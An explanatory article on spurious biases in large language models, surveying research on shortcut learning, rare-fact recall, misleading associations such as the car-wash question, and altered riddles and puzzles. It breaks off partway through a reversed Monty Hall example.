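# Spurious biases in large language models: how they cause failures on real tasks, how to detect them, and when not to use the models

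## What is a spurious bias in a language model?

A spurious bias is a large language model's tendency to base its answers on accidental associations between words and answers. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing, from which it learns grammar, facts and styles of argument, but also many accidental associations. Answers based on such an association may be right for a long time, but they go wrong in a regular pattern when the model is given text in which the association no longer holds.

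An older name for the problem is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before German audiences in the early twentieth century. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the same problem in machine learning, recounts that Hans got the right answers by responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's posture rather than by calculating.

### How developers train a model and users put it to work

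Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large general collection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale at billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model holds a broad range of information but is not yet specialised for any particular task.

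Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one kind of work. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses, which teaches a text-predictor to follow requests, like an assistant. Many recent systems are then trained with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Some of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

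In-context learning uses a few solved examples in the prompt to guide a model's answer, without training the model further. For example, a user might provide three customer complaints with their categories, and the model then categorizes a fourth in the same way.

A downstream task is the particular job that someone gives a general model, such as sorting complaints or answering clinical questions. The people who assembled the training text mostly did not have that job in mind, so the model may have learned links that do not hold for it. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, point out that a link learned in pre-training becomes spurious when it is no longer valid in the material the model meets later. They treat a reasoning question as a combination of a logical structure, which determines the answer, and the events and names it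 mentions, which do not. Because nobody collects text at random, certain events appear more often with certain conclusions, and a model can learn to infer the conclusion from the event without using the logic. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can add more such links, and so can a prompt. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, describe a prompt in which every example that mentions flowers is labelled "positive", which may lead the model to apply that label to the next text about flowers.

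### The cue, the shortcut and the bias

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in the task itself. A shortcut is a rule that a model follows and that relies on such a link. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also distinguishes the correlation, which is in the data, from the shortcut, which is in the model. The distinction matters because a dataset can contain many spurious correlations that a given model never uses. Spurious bias is the tendency that results in the model when it follows a shortcut, and it appears as a systematic pattern of errors.

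The definition can take a formal shape. Write C for the cue (a word, a name, a format) and Y for the correct label. The correlation is a candidate for spuriousness when

P_train(Y = y | C = c) ≠ P_use(Y = y | C = c).

This means that, among inputs containing the cue, the share whose correct label is y differs between the training data and the data the model is used on. The harm depends on the size of this difference and on how heavily the model relies on the cue.

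Suppose a company trains a model to sort restaurant reviews into positive and negative. A certain chef's name appears in 100 of the training reviews, and 90 of those are positive. If the model learns to label every review with his name as positive, it is right on 90% of those reviews. The company then opens its service in a new market where the chef has a worse reputation, and the probability that a review with his name is positive falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The model has not changed, but its rule is now right only 30% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

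This may barely change the model's overall accuracy. If the name occurs in 2% of all reviews and the model gets 95% of the others right, total accuracy falls from 94.9% to 93.7%. A team could easily dismiss that drop as noise, even though the model is labeling every negative review of this chef as positive.

The problem was already visible in the training data. Of the original 100 reviews, the rule gets all 90 positive ones right and all 10 negative ones wrong. Worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the subgroup of cases where the model does worst, was therefore 0% before the company left its home market. Ordinary training does not account for this subgroup separately because it minimises the average error over all examples, as Jiang and colleagues explain, and a cue that is right nine times in ten lowers that average quickly. Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated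 ones, and a single name is a much simpler pattern than the meaning of a paragraph.

Sometimes a training set contains no examples that contradict a spurious rule. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained a model on real restaurant reviews, using only positive reviews that mention ambiance and negative reviews that do not. All 4,038 examples fit the rule that a review is positive if it mentions ambiance, and the model learned that rule. The test set was 4,279 held-out reviews that break this link. Testing the model on reviews filtered in the same way as the training set would not have revealed the problem.

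A spurious cue can affect a model's actions as well as the labels it assigns. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports this bias in agents, which are models that can call outside software. The agents learn to associate a cue in the request with a particular tool, and they call that tool when the cue appears, whether or not the task needs it.

### What a spurious bias is not

Language models make many mistakes that have nothing to do with shortcuts. For example, a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question on different occasions. Taking the majority answer over several attempts removes many of these errors. It doesn't help with the model that follows the chef's name, because that model gives the same wrong answer every time.

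A spurious bias also differs from missing knowledge, where the model fails because it lacks a fact and supplying the fact fixes the failure. In the review example, the model already has the facts it needs. The review may state outright that the soup was cold and the bill was wrong, and the model still answers "positive". The two faults are harder to tell apart when the answer depends on facts outside the prompt, because a model that lacks a fact may rely on a spurious cue instead, and then it has both faults.

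The word "bias" causes the most confusion because in ordinary speech it means prejudice. Song and colleagues explain in a footnote to their survey that they mean systematic error, not cultural or social bias. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023), a guide for practitioners, discusses "Spurious Biases" and "Fairness and Bias" under separate headings. Spurious bias and prejudice overlap only partly. If the chef's name signals his ethnic origin, and the model has learned to link names of that origin with poor reviews, then the same rule is both a shortcut and a prejudice. But a preference for reviews that mention ambiance wrongs no social group. And a stereotype that matches the statistics of the place where the model is used can be accurate on average and still be unjust to the person being judged.

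### When does a correlation count as spurious?

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other and the link comes from chance or a third factor. Machine-learning researchers rarely use this definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. More common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it fails to carry over to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is something a human would not use (53). Many papers gave more than one reason. The causal definition would also rule out some useful correlations. High tides coincide with bright nights because the moon governs both, so someone could predict the tide fairly well by looking at the sky.

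The definition based on a change between training and use belongs to the largest of these groups and shares its weakness. No rule generalises to every possible dataset, so "it does not generalise" means little unless someone specifies which data they mean. Bell and Wang observe that researchers seldom do. This is less of a problem for a company with a particular market, which can at least describe the reviews it expects to receive.

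Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the most radical position in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. If there are two labels, each should have a probability of exactly 0.5 given any single word. Their example is the word "amazing" in a film review. It usually accompanies praise, but negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning, so a competent reader would not judge the review by that word alone.

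They also give an account of how the skew gets in. Start from a balanced pool of texts. Whenever a collector draws a negative text that contains the word in question, he throws it back with probability r and draws again. Among the texts with that word, the share of positive ones then settles at 1/(2 − r). To reach the 90% of the chef's name, the collector would have to reject eight out of nine negative reviews that mention him. The size of the sample does not appear in the formula, so gathering more reviews by the same method leaves the skew where it was and only makes it easier to detect. For detection they propose a standard test,

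z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n),

where p is the observed share of one label among n texts with the word. The chef's name scores (0.9 − 0.5)/0.05 = 8. Even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words at once, as they did on one dataset, anything above roughly 5 is too large to blame on chance.

The word "amazing" would also fail this test, though most people would want a review-sorter to use it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" may go with positive reviews, but a town that dislikes pizza is easier to imagine than one where "amazing" is an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. He builds a toy language in which reviews are about pizza or sushi and a single number, α, sets how strongly pizza goes with praise, so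 that the share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2. An α of 0.8 gives the 90% of the chef's name, and an α of −0.4 gives the 30% of the new market, so a link of this kind can break when the setting changes. Even with α at zero, the other words would still be informative unless reviewers also wrote "isn't" exactly as often as "is", whether or not they liked the food, which does not happen in real text. Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone cannot identify the dangerous correlations. Somebody has to know the task well enough to say, for instance, that replacing one actor's name with another's should not change the verdict of a film review.

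*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) expresses this intuition as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text without it would produce the label. A director's name scores low on both, so a model's predictions should not depend on it. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a reader needs both the word and the rest of the text to choose the correct label. Early work on datasets of sentence pairs treated "not" as a spurious cue for contradiction, which was partly right because the word alone does not establish one. But when Joshi and colleagues removed necessary cues like this from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped significantly.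 With such words, the fault to look for is that the model ignores the surrounding text.

The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues want to measure whether a machine understands language, but they accept that someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately benefits from letting the model use the word "amazing". That resolves much of the disagreement for practical work, but it leaves open what to do about the training data. The usual remedy is balancing, which means adding or deleting examples until the cue no longer predicts the label.

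Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing cannot fully solve the problem of spurious correlations. For example, a training set of four texts might label "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could balance the pairs too, then the triples, and so on, but once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the model has nothing left to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would work.

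They doubt that it would be worth finding. Readers constantly rely on defaults, such as that people are glad to receive a gift, and a model without any would understand text poorly. They make an exception for social stereotypes, because the harm gives developers a reason to remove the link. In other cases, they would often prefer a model that abstains or asks when it has too little context. To illustrate this, they gave a review-sorting model of the time the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could come from a delighted viewer or a disappointed one. The model answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence. They admit that one sentence proves little about how common the fault is.

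One argument for defaults uses the question "Who is the president of the United States?" In 2022, without further context, "Joe Biden" was the sensible answer. The right answer was Donald Trump for someone asking about 2019, and Josiah Bartlet for someone watching the first season of *The West Wing*. A model needs a default to answer the question without context, but it would get the other two cases wrong if it gave that default regardless of context.

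## Why do models get facts wrong that they appear to know?

A language model learns facts as a by-product of predicting text, so it best recalls the facts its training text repeated most often. It never learns some rare facts. It learns others well enough to state them when asked directly, but contradicts them when the question also contains a more common association.

### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a fact varies with how often the fact appears in its training data. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet was born. They then asked the questions closed-book, meaning that the model had to answer without search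 or supplied documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model of that year, got about 25% right when around ten training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when ten thousand did.

Questions about obscure subjects don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

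In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern with a measure that is easier to obtain, the number of people who view a subject's Wikipedia page. They wrote 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 35% of them right, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo 6B, a far smaller model, got 15% of those, so greater size helped very little. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model like BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to match people on rare questions, although their introduction gives 10^15. Both figures come from extending a trend line far beyond the largest model they tested, so they are weak forecasts.

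When a model lacks a fact, it often guesses from a cue, and a correct guess hides the gap in its knowledge. Mallen and colleagues noticed that models inferred nationality from a person's name and tended to answer "red" when asked for the colour of something obscure. On questions about which country a place is in, accuracy was high and unrelated to the place's popularity, which suggests that models could guess the country from the place's name.

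*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), explains how training causes these errors. Because training minimises average error, a fact's expected influence on the model is proportional to its share of the text. A rare fact therefore affects the model only occasionally, and later training on common material can overwrite that effect. A generic guess may also reduce the error more easily than the true answer. In the survey's example, a model predicts that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. The same weakness affects minor languages, local customs, specialist fields and recent events, where a model may repeat outdated information such as old medical guidance.

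The percentages from 2022 don't reflect how much current models can recall, because recent models hold many more facts. Researchers have turned to studying cases in which a model has the fact but still answers wrongly.

### The key-and-task model

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mathematical account of these cases. (To hallucinate, in this field, is to produce a fluent statement that is false or unsupported.) They describe answering as a sequence:

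prompt z → key k → task t → answer y.

A key is a feature of the prompt that signals what kind of question it is. A task is the relation or rule the model then applies. Suppose someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The key "50 metres" leads to the task of choosing transport by distance, which gives the answer "walk", whereas the key "car wash" leads to the task of working out what the job requires, which gives the answer "drive" because the car has to be there.

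The model does not have to settle on one key and one task. It spreads its belief over the possible pairs, and the probability of an answer is the sum over all of them:

P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z; k, t).

Before the prompt has any influence, each pair has a starting weight π(k, t) = π(k) · π(t | k). This is how often the key occurs in the training text, multiplied by how often that task goes with that key. The prompt then multiplies each pair's weight by a factor w, which is larger the better the pair fits the prompt. Write s for the shortcut pair and * for the correct one. If each pair leads to its own answer with equal certainty, then

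P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≈ (π_s / π_*) · (w_s / w_*).

Suppose the shortcut pair is 30 times as frequent as the correct pair. The correct answer is then more likely only if the prompt's evidence favours it by more than 30 to 1. If the evidence favours it by only 10 to 1, the shortcut answer is still 3 times as likely (30/10), so the model gives the shortcut answer 75% of the time. At 90 to 1, the correct answer is 3 times as likely, and the model gives it 75% of the time.

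Either part of the weight can lead the model to follow the shortcut. In the car-wash question, the model selects the wrong key, which Hu and colleagues call key-selection bias. They illustrate the other failure, task-retrieval bias, with a question that describes a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and asks the model to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. Einstein appears with special relativity so often in the training text that the model may answer "Einstein" despite the "not".

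The central theorem is a stronger claim than the ratio above. Hu and colleagues assume that the prompt does not shift the odds between the two candidates, so the evidence term drops out and it follows almost immediately that the more frequent pair wins. They defend this assumption for keys that rarely appeared together in training, where the model had no chance to learn which of them matters more. They accept that it fails for keys that often appeared together.

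An appendix relaxes the assumption by letting the prompt raise or lower each pair's weight by a factor of at most B. The evidence can then favour one pair over the other by at most B², so the shortcut is certain to win only if its frequency advantage exceeds B². With an advantage of 30, B must be below about 5.5. If prompts can change the weights by more than that, the correct answer may win. Nobody knows the value of B for the commercial models that Hu and colleagues tested.

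The proof also drops a correction factor because it is bounded, but the factor can be large enough to change the result. Suppose the shortcut task accounts for 30% of the uses of its key, and the correct task for 1% of the uses of its own key. Under the theorem, the shortcut has a 30-to-1 advantage. But if neither key ever occurs with the other task, the key alone determines the task, and the advantage disappears. The key-and-task model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about how a shortcut could win, which experiments have to test.

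### Similar scientists

Hu and colleagues built a set of tests called TrapQA. They took Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names, and selected the pairs with the most similar profiles. Google's Gemini then wrote a description that fits both scientists in a pair and added one fact that rules out one of them. For example, a description that fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten ends with the fact that this scientist never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten. Filtering left 2,925 questions.

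In the main test, the model saw the description and the two names and had to choose between them. In separate conversations, it answered two yes-or-no questions about the deciding fact, such as whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did. In a third test, it received both scientists' full profiles along with the description. No model could search the web.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Wrong, names only | Both separate facts right | Wrong although both facts right | Wrong, profiles supplied |
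|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.90% | 76.34% | 18.99% | 0.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.22% | 86.26% | 2.62% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | non-reasoning | 37.23% | 59.52% | 34.46% | 3.38% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | reasoning | 10.56% | 79.28% | 6.04% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | low | 2.50% | 97.13% | 2.01% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | high | 3.15% | 97.74% | 2.59% | 0% |
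| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.76% | 85.54% | 7.91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.26% | 87.04% | 6.25% | 0% |

The fifth column covers only the questions for which the model got both separate facts right. Claude on its low setting still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of these, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. Across the eight settings, the share of errors that occurred when the model got both facts right ranged from 36% to 80%. Missing knowledge also mattered, since every model did much worse when it got at least one fact wrong.

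These figures probably overstate how often a model had the knowledge and failed to use it, because a model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck. Gemini's low error rates may also be misleading, since Gemini wrote the questions. GPT-5.2 got 11.4% of 1,500 similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings wrong, so the problem is not limited to questions about scientists.

The experiment gives less support to frequency as the cause. In all eight settings, models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what should happen if they favored the names that appeared most often in their training text. GPT-5.2 on high chose wrongly in 8.2% of those cases, against 13.5% of the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular award, institution or role, and has little to do with general fame.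 That is plausible, but they could not count such links in the training text of commercial models.

The work on rare facts suggests another explanation, which is that models recall more about famous people, including facts that rule them out as the answer. In the example above, a model that remembers Einstein's Nobel Prize can eliminate him. The answers to the separate questions fit this explanation. When GPT-5.2 on high got only one of the two facts right, it chose the wrong scientist 46% of the time if it had missed the fact that rules him out, and 32% of the time if it had missed the fact about the right one. The other seven settings showed the same difference.

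### Walk or drive?

The car-wash question began as a social media post in February 2026. According to Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, the person who posted it tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this fault "salience bias" and quotes a reply that recommended driving only for someone who has trouble walking.

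Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions of this kind for the other half of TrapQA. They started from words that people strongly associate with each other and had GPT write situations in which the association suggests the wrong action. Claude proofread the questions, and the researchers removed weak ones by hand. In one question, maintenance staff want to try a new key in a mower's fuel cap, and the user asks whether to walk over or drive the mower there. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 36.4%. DeepSeek ran in its non-reasoning mode, and Hu and colleagues do not report the other models' reasoning settings.

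Error rates alone cannot show whether the evidence in a prompt influences a model's choice at all. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured that influence directly in seven open models from the Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS families. They asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and then asked the same about a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that took account of the need for the car would favour driving to the car wash at every distance.

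None of them did. As the distance grew, each model moved from walking to driving in much the same way for both destinations. The car wash only multiplied each model's odds of recommending driving by a roughly constant factor, which ranged from 7 to 24,000 across the models (2.0 to 10.1 in natural log-odds). For six of the models, this increase was too small to make them recommend driving at short distances, and they switched only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving to the car wash at every distance, but mainly because it had little preference for walking, even for a coffee 10 metres away.

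This counts against the assumption in the central theorem, because the prompt did shift the odds, and by a huge amount in some models. It fits the weaker version, in which evidence affects the answer but a strong association can outweigh it. An association of 30 to 1 is 3.4 in log-odds. If the car wash lowers that by only 2.0, the model still favours walking by about 4 to 1. But Li and colleagues measured the strength of the association in the models' answers, and did not trace it to the frequency of anything in the training text.

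They also point out that a model may say "drive" without considering the car, because driving is the cautious answer. To detect this, they wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. One pair differs only in whether the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. In July 2026 they gave these pairs to ten models at their default reasoning settings. Claude Opus 4.6 made essentially no errors when the requirement applied, but in 18% of the cases where it did not apply, the model answered as if it did. GPT-5.4 did this in 31% of those cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the ten, in 12%, and human raters in 10%.

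The models also still make the original mistake. The ten models chose correctly 73% of the time when a task required an object to be present, as a car must be at a car wash, and at least 92% of the time for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they said "drive" in only 46% of their answers.

Instructions that correct the error on their own can fail inside a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in 100 of 100 trials with a short set of reasoning instructions. When the same instructions were inside two longer prompts like those used in products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. A team that tests only the short instructions could easily conclude that it had solved the problem.

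### Comparing two things

Questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" allow a cleaner test, because the model can also state the two lengths separately. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to make such comparisons across ten quantities, including the heights of mountains and the hotness of peppers. Comparing the figures a model stated gave the right answer substantially more often than asking the model the question directly.

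Lehmann and colleagues identified three cues that the models used instead: how popular each item is, which one the question mentions first, and how closely each item's name is associated with words such as "longest". These cues often point to the right answer, since people write a lot about the tallest mountain. The researchers therefore selected questions in which each cue was right half the time, independently of the others. They divided a model's accuracy when a cue was right by its accuracy when the cue was wrong. For popularity, this ratio was between about 1.1 and 1.25, where 1.25 would mean, for example, 60% accuracy against 48%. Word association had a slightly smaller effect. The order of the two items had the largest effect, with a ratio of almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B.

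When making comparisons, larger models relied more on their own figures, particularly when those figures were accurate or far apart. Better knowledge did not explain their advantage, because Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had more accurate figures than some much larger models but made worse comparisons. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. But in many of the reasoning texts the researchers read, the model appeared to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it.

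*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines where the popularity cue comes from. In the training text of OLMo-2, a family of fully open models, France appears about 211 million times and Brazil about 67 million times, although Brazil is some fifteen times larger. Across all countries, larger ones tend to appear more often (the correlation between area and frequency is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). A model that picks the country that appears more often in its training text as the larger one will therefore be right fairly often, but it will wrongly choose France over Brazil.

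In small models of 163 million parameters trained from scratch, the cue that best predicted the models' answers changed during training. At first they chose the item that had appeared more often. Later they favoured either the first or the last item in the question. Finally they began to compare the values, but only if at least 0.1% of the training text consisted of worked comparisons. With 0.01% or less, they kept choosing by position.

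The researchers then changed the training text so that all countries appeared about equally often. The early preference for frequent names nearly disappeared, and the models learned to compare values sooner. This provides causal evidence about frequency, which TrapQA lacks. However, the models were very small, and evening out the countries also changed the topics of the text.

Chan and colleagues could only observe the larger OLMo-2 models. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare countries by area, while the 13-billion and 32-billion models did. At the earliest available point in the 32-billion model's training, name frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 tests. These included eight of the nine tests that asked for the *smaller* item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge cannot explain the preference. If models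 mostly stop relying on raw frequency as they learn, that would help explain why the much larger models in TrapQA showed no preference for the more famous scientist.

### How far does retrieval repair these errors?

Retrieval means fetching relevant documents and placing them in the prompt before the model answers. It works very well when the documents contain the answer. When Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models the right passage from Wikipedia, the models no longer did worse on rare facts than on common ones. In TrapQA, supplying the two profiles reduced errors to zero in six of the eight settings. Li and colleagues saw a similar improvement when they stated the hidden requirement, for instance that the couch was too heavy to carry. The models that had been missing the requirement improved most, with Llama 4 Scout gaining 16 percentage points.

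A real search does not always find the right passage. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top result of an automatic search, 17% of the questions went from wrong to right, but 10% went from right to wrong. For the questions that went from right to wrong, the retrieved passage contained the answer only 14% of the time, compared with 42% overall. Unhelpful passages led GPT-3 to change correct answers. Mallen and colleagues got better results by searching only when the subject was obscure, which raised accuracy to 46.5%, about 5 points above any method that treated all questions alike. A current model would need a new threshold for obscurity, because it can answer more questions correctly without a search, and a bad search result could make those answers wrong.

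Models can also make the opposite mistake and follow their memory over a correct document. Mallen and colleagues cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, in which models built to use retrieved text sometimes ignored it and answered from memory. TrapQA may contain a recent case. DeepSeek V3.2 in its non-reasoning mode chose the wrong scientist 99 times when given both profiles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its low setting did so five times. Some of these errors may be misreadings, since the test did not distinguish those from reliance on memory. DeepSeek made no such errors with reasoning on, and neither did Claude on its high setting.

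Documents also help catch errors after the model has answered. Hu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer the scientist questions and compared ways of spotting its errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A program that checked the answer against both scientists' profiles scored 0.987. Methods that relied only on the model's internal activity or its uncertainty scored at most 0.657, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

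## Why do models give the familiar answer to a problem that has been changed?

A famous puzzle appears on many web pages, nearly always with the same solution, so a model can learn to link the puzzle's wording directly to its answer. If someone changes a detail that the solution depends on, most of the wording stays the same, and the model may still give the published answer. In the key-and-task model of Hu and colleagues, the wording is the key and the published solution is the task. Retrieval cannot help, because the prompt already contains everything the model needs. The car-wash question also contained everything the model needed, but it misled models through an everyday association rather than one well-known text.

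### Riddles without a trick

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the day he leaves to Monday. There is then nothing to solve, because one night after Sunday is Monday, but a model that relies on the familiar wording may still give the horse as the explanation.

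They made 30 such pairs by collecting riddles from the internet and altering a few words in each to remove the trick. Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, which gave 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, and extended reasoning was off for every model. The researchers also gave six of the questions to each of 100 people.

The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the real ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if the trick were still there.

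| Model (reasoning off) | Right, real riddles | Right, trick removed | Looked for a trick after its removal | Real riddles recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% | 77.8% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% | 3.4% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.8% | 48.3% | 63.3% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 46.6% | 58.5% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% | 68.4% | 30% |
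| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.4% | 38.0% | 63.7% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% | 37.3% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 51.5% | 36.0% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.1% | 53.4% | 41.8% | 3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 7 points lower on riddles altered to remove the trick, while the other eight models scored 20 to 69 points lower. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the nine on the real riddles and the lowest on the altered ones.

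The last column comes from a memorisation check. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of them (a rank correlation of 0.88). For a particular riddle, each standard deviation of closer recall was associated with 43% higher odds of a right answer on the original and 24% lower odds on the altered version. This is a correlation, but it is hard to explain unless the memorised text plays some part in the errors. Memorising a riddle does not always lead to the error. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 recited equally many riddles, but only Claude regularly gave the old kind of answer to the new question.

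The comparison with people is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. The remaining participants had no memorized solution to mislead them. It would be fairer to compare models with people who know the original riddles by heart, some of whom would probably also answer "the horse".

### Hard puzzles made easy

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 97 well-known logic and mathematics puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They edited each puzzle as little as possible to make the answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles". Their tests included reasoning models.

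One of the originals concerns an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. Each meeting either leaves the difference between two colour counts unchanged or shifts it by 3. For all of them to end up maroon, for example, the purple and yellow counts must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Every purple one can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings they are all maroon.

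All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the original puzzles. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, from 75.3% to 19.6%. On 20 of the 97 easy versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's.

To check whether the models were just bad at these easy problems, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of them into new settings. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. All nine models in this test did better on the new versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. The models could therefore do some of the reasoning that they had failed to do when the text resembled a famous puzzle. o3 rose only from 75% to 80%, or about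 three questions, which is too few to say much about that model.

Models also did badly on a larger set of altered puzzles. For *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, each with a different answer from the original. The models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the variants o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

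### A reversed Monty Hall problem

Disguising a problem can also make it harder, even when the original solution still applies. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (June 2026) tested models from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4, each with and without reasoning. The models solved famous probability paradoxes almost perfectly. When the researchers told the same problems as different stories, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. The true effect of familiarity may be larger, because some of the stronger models still recognised the original problems.

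One problem in the set reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it and offers a swap. Swapping wins two times in three. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who will pay to have it back. The host doesn't know this sheep is special. He opens one of the other two doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

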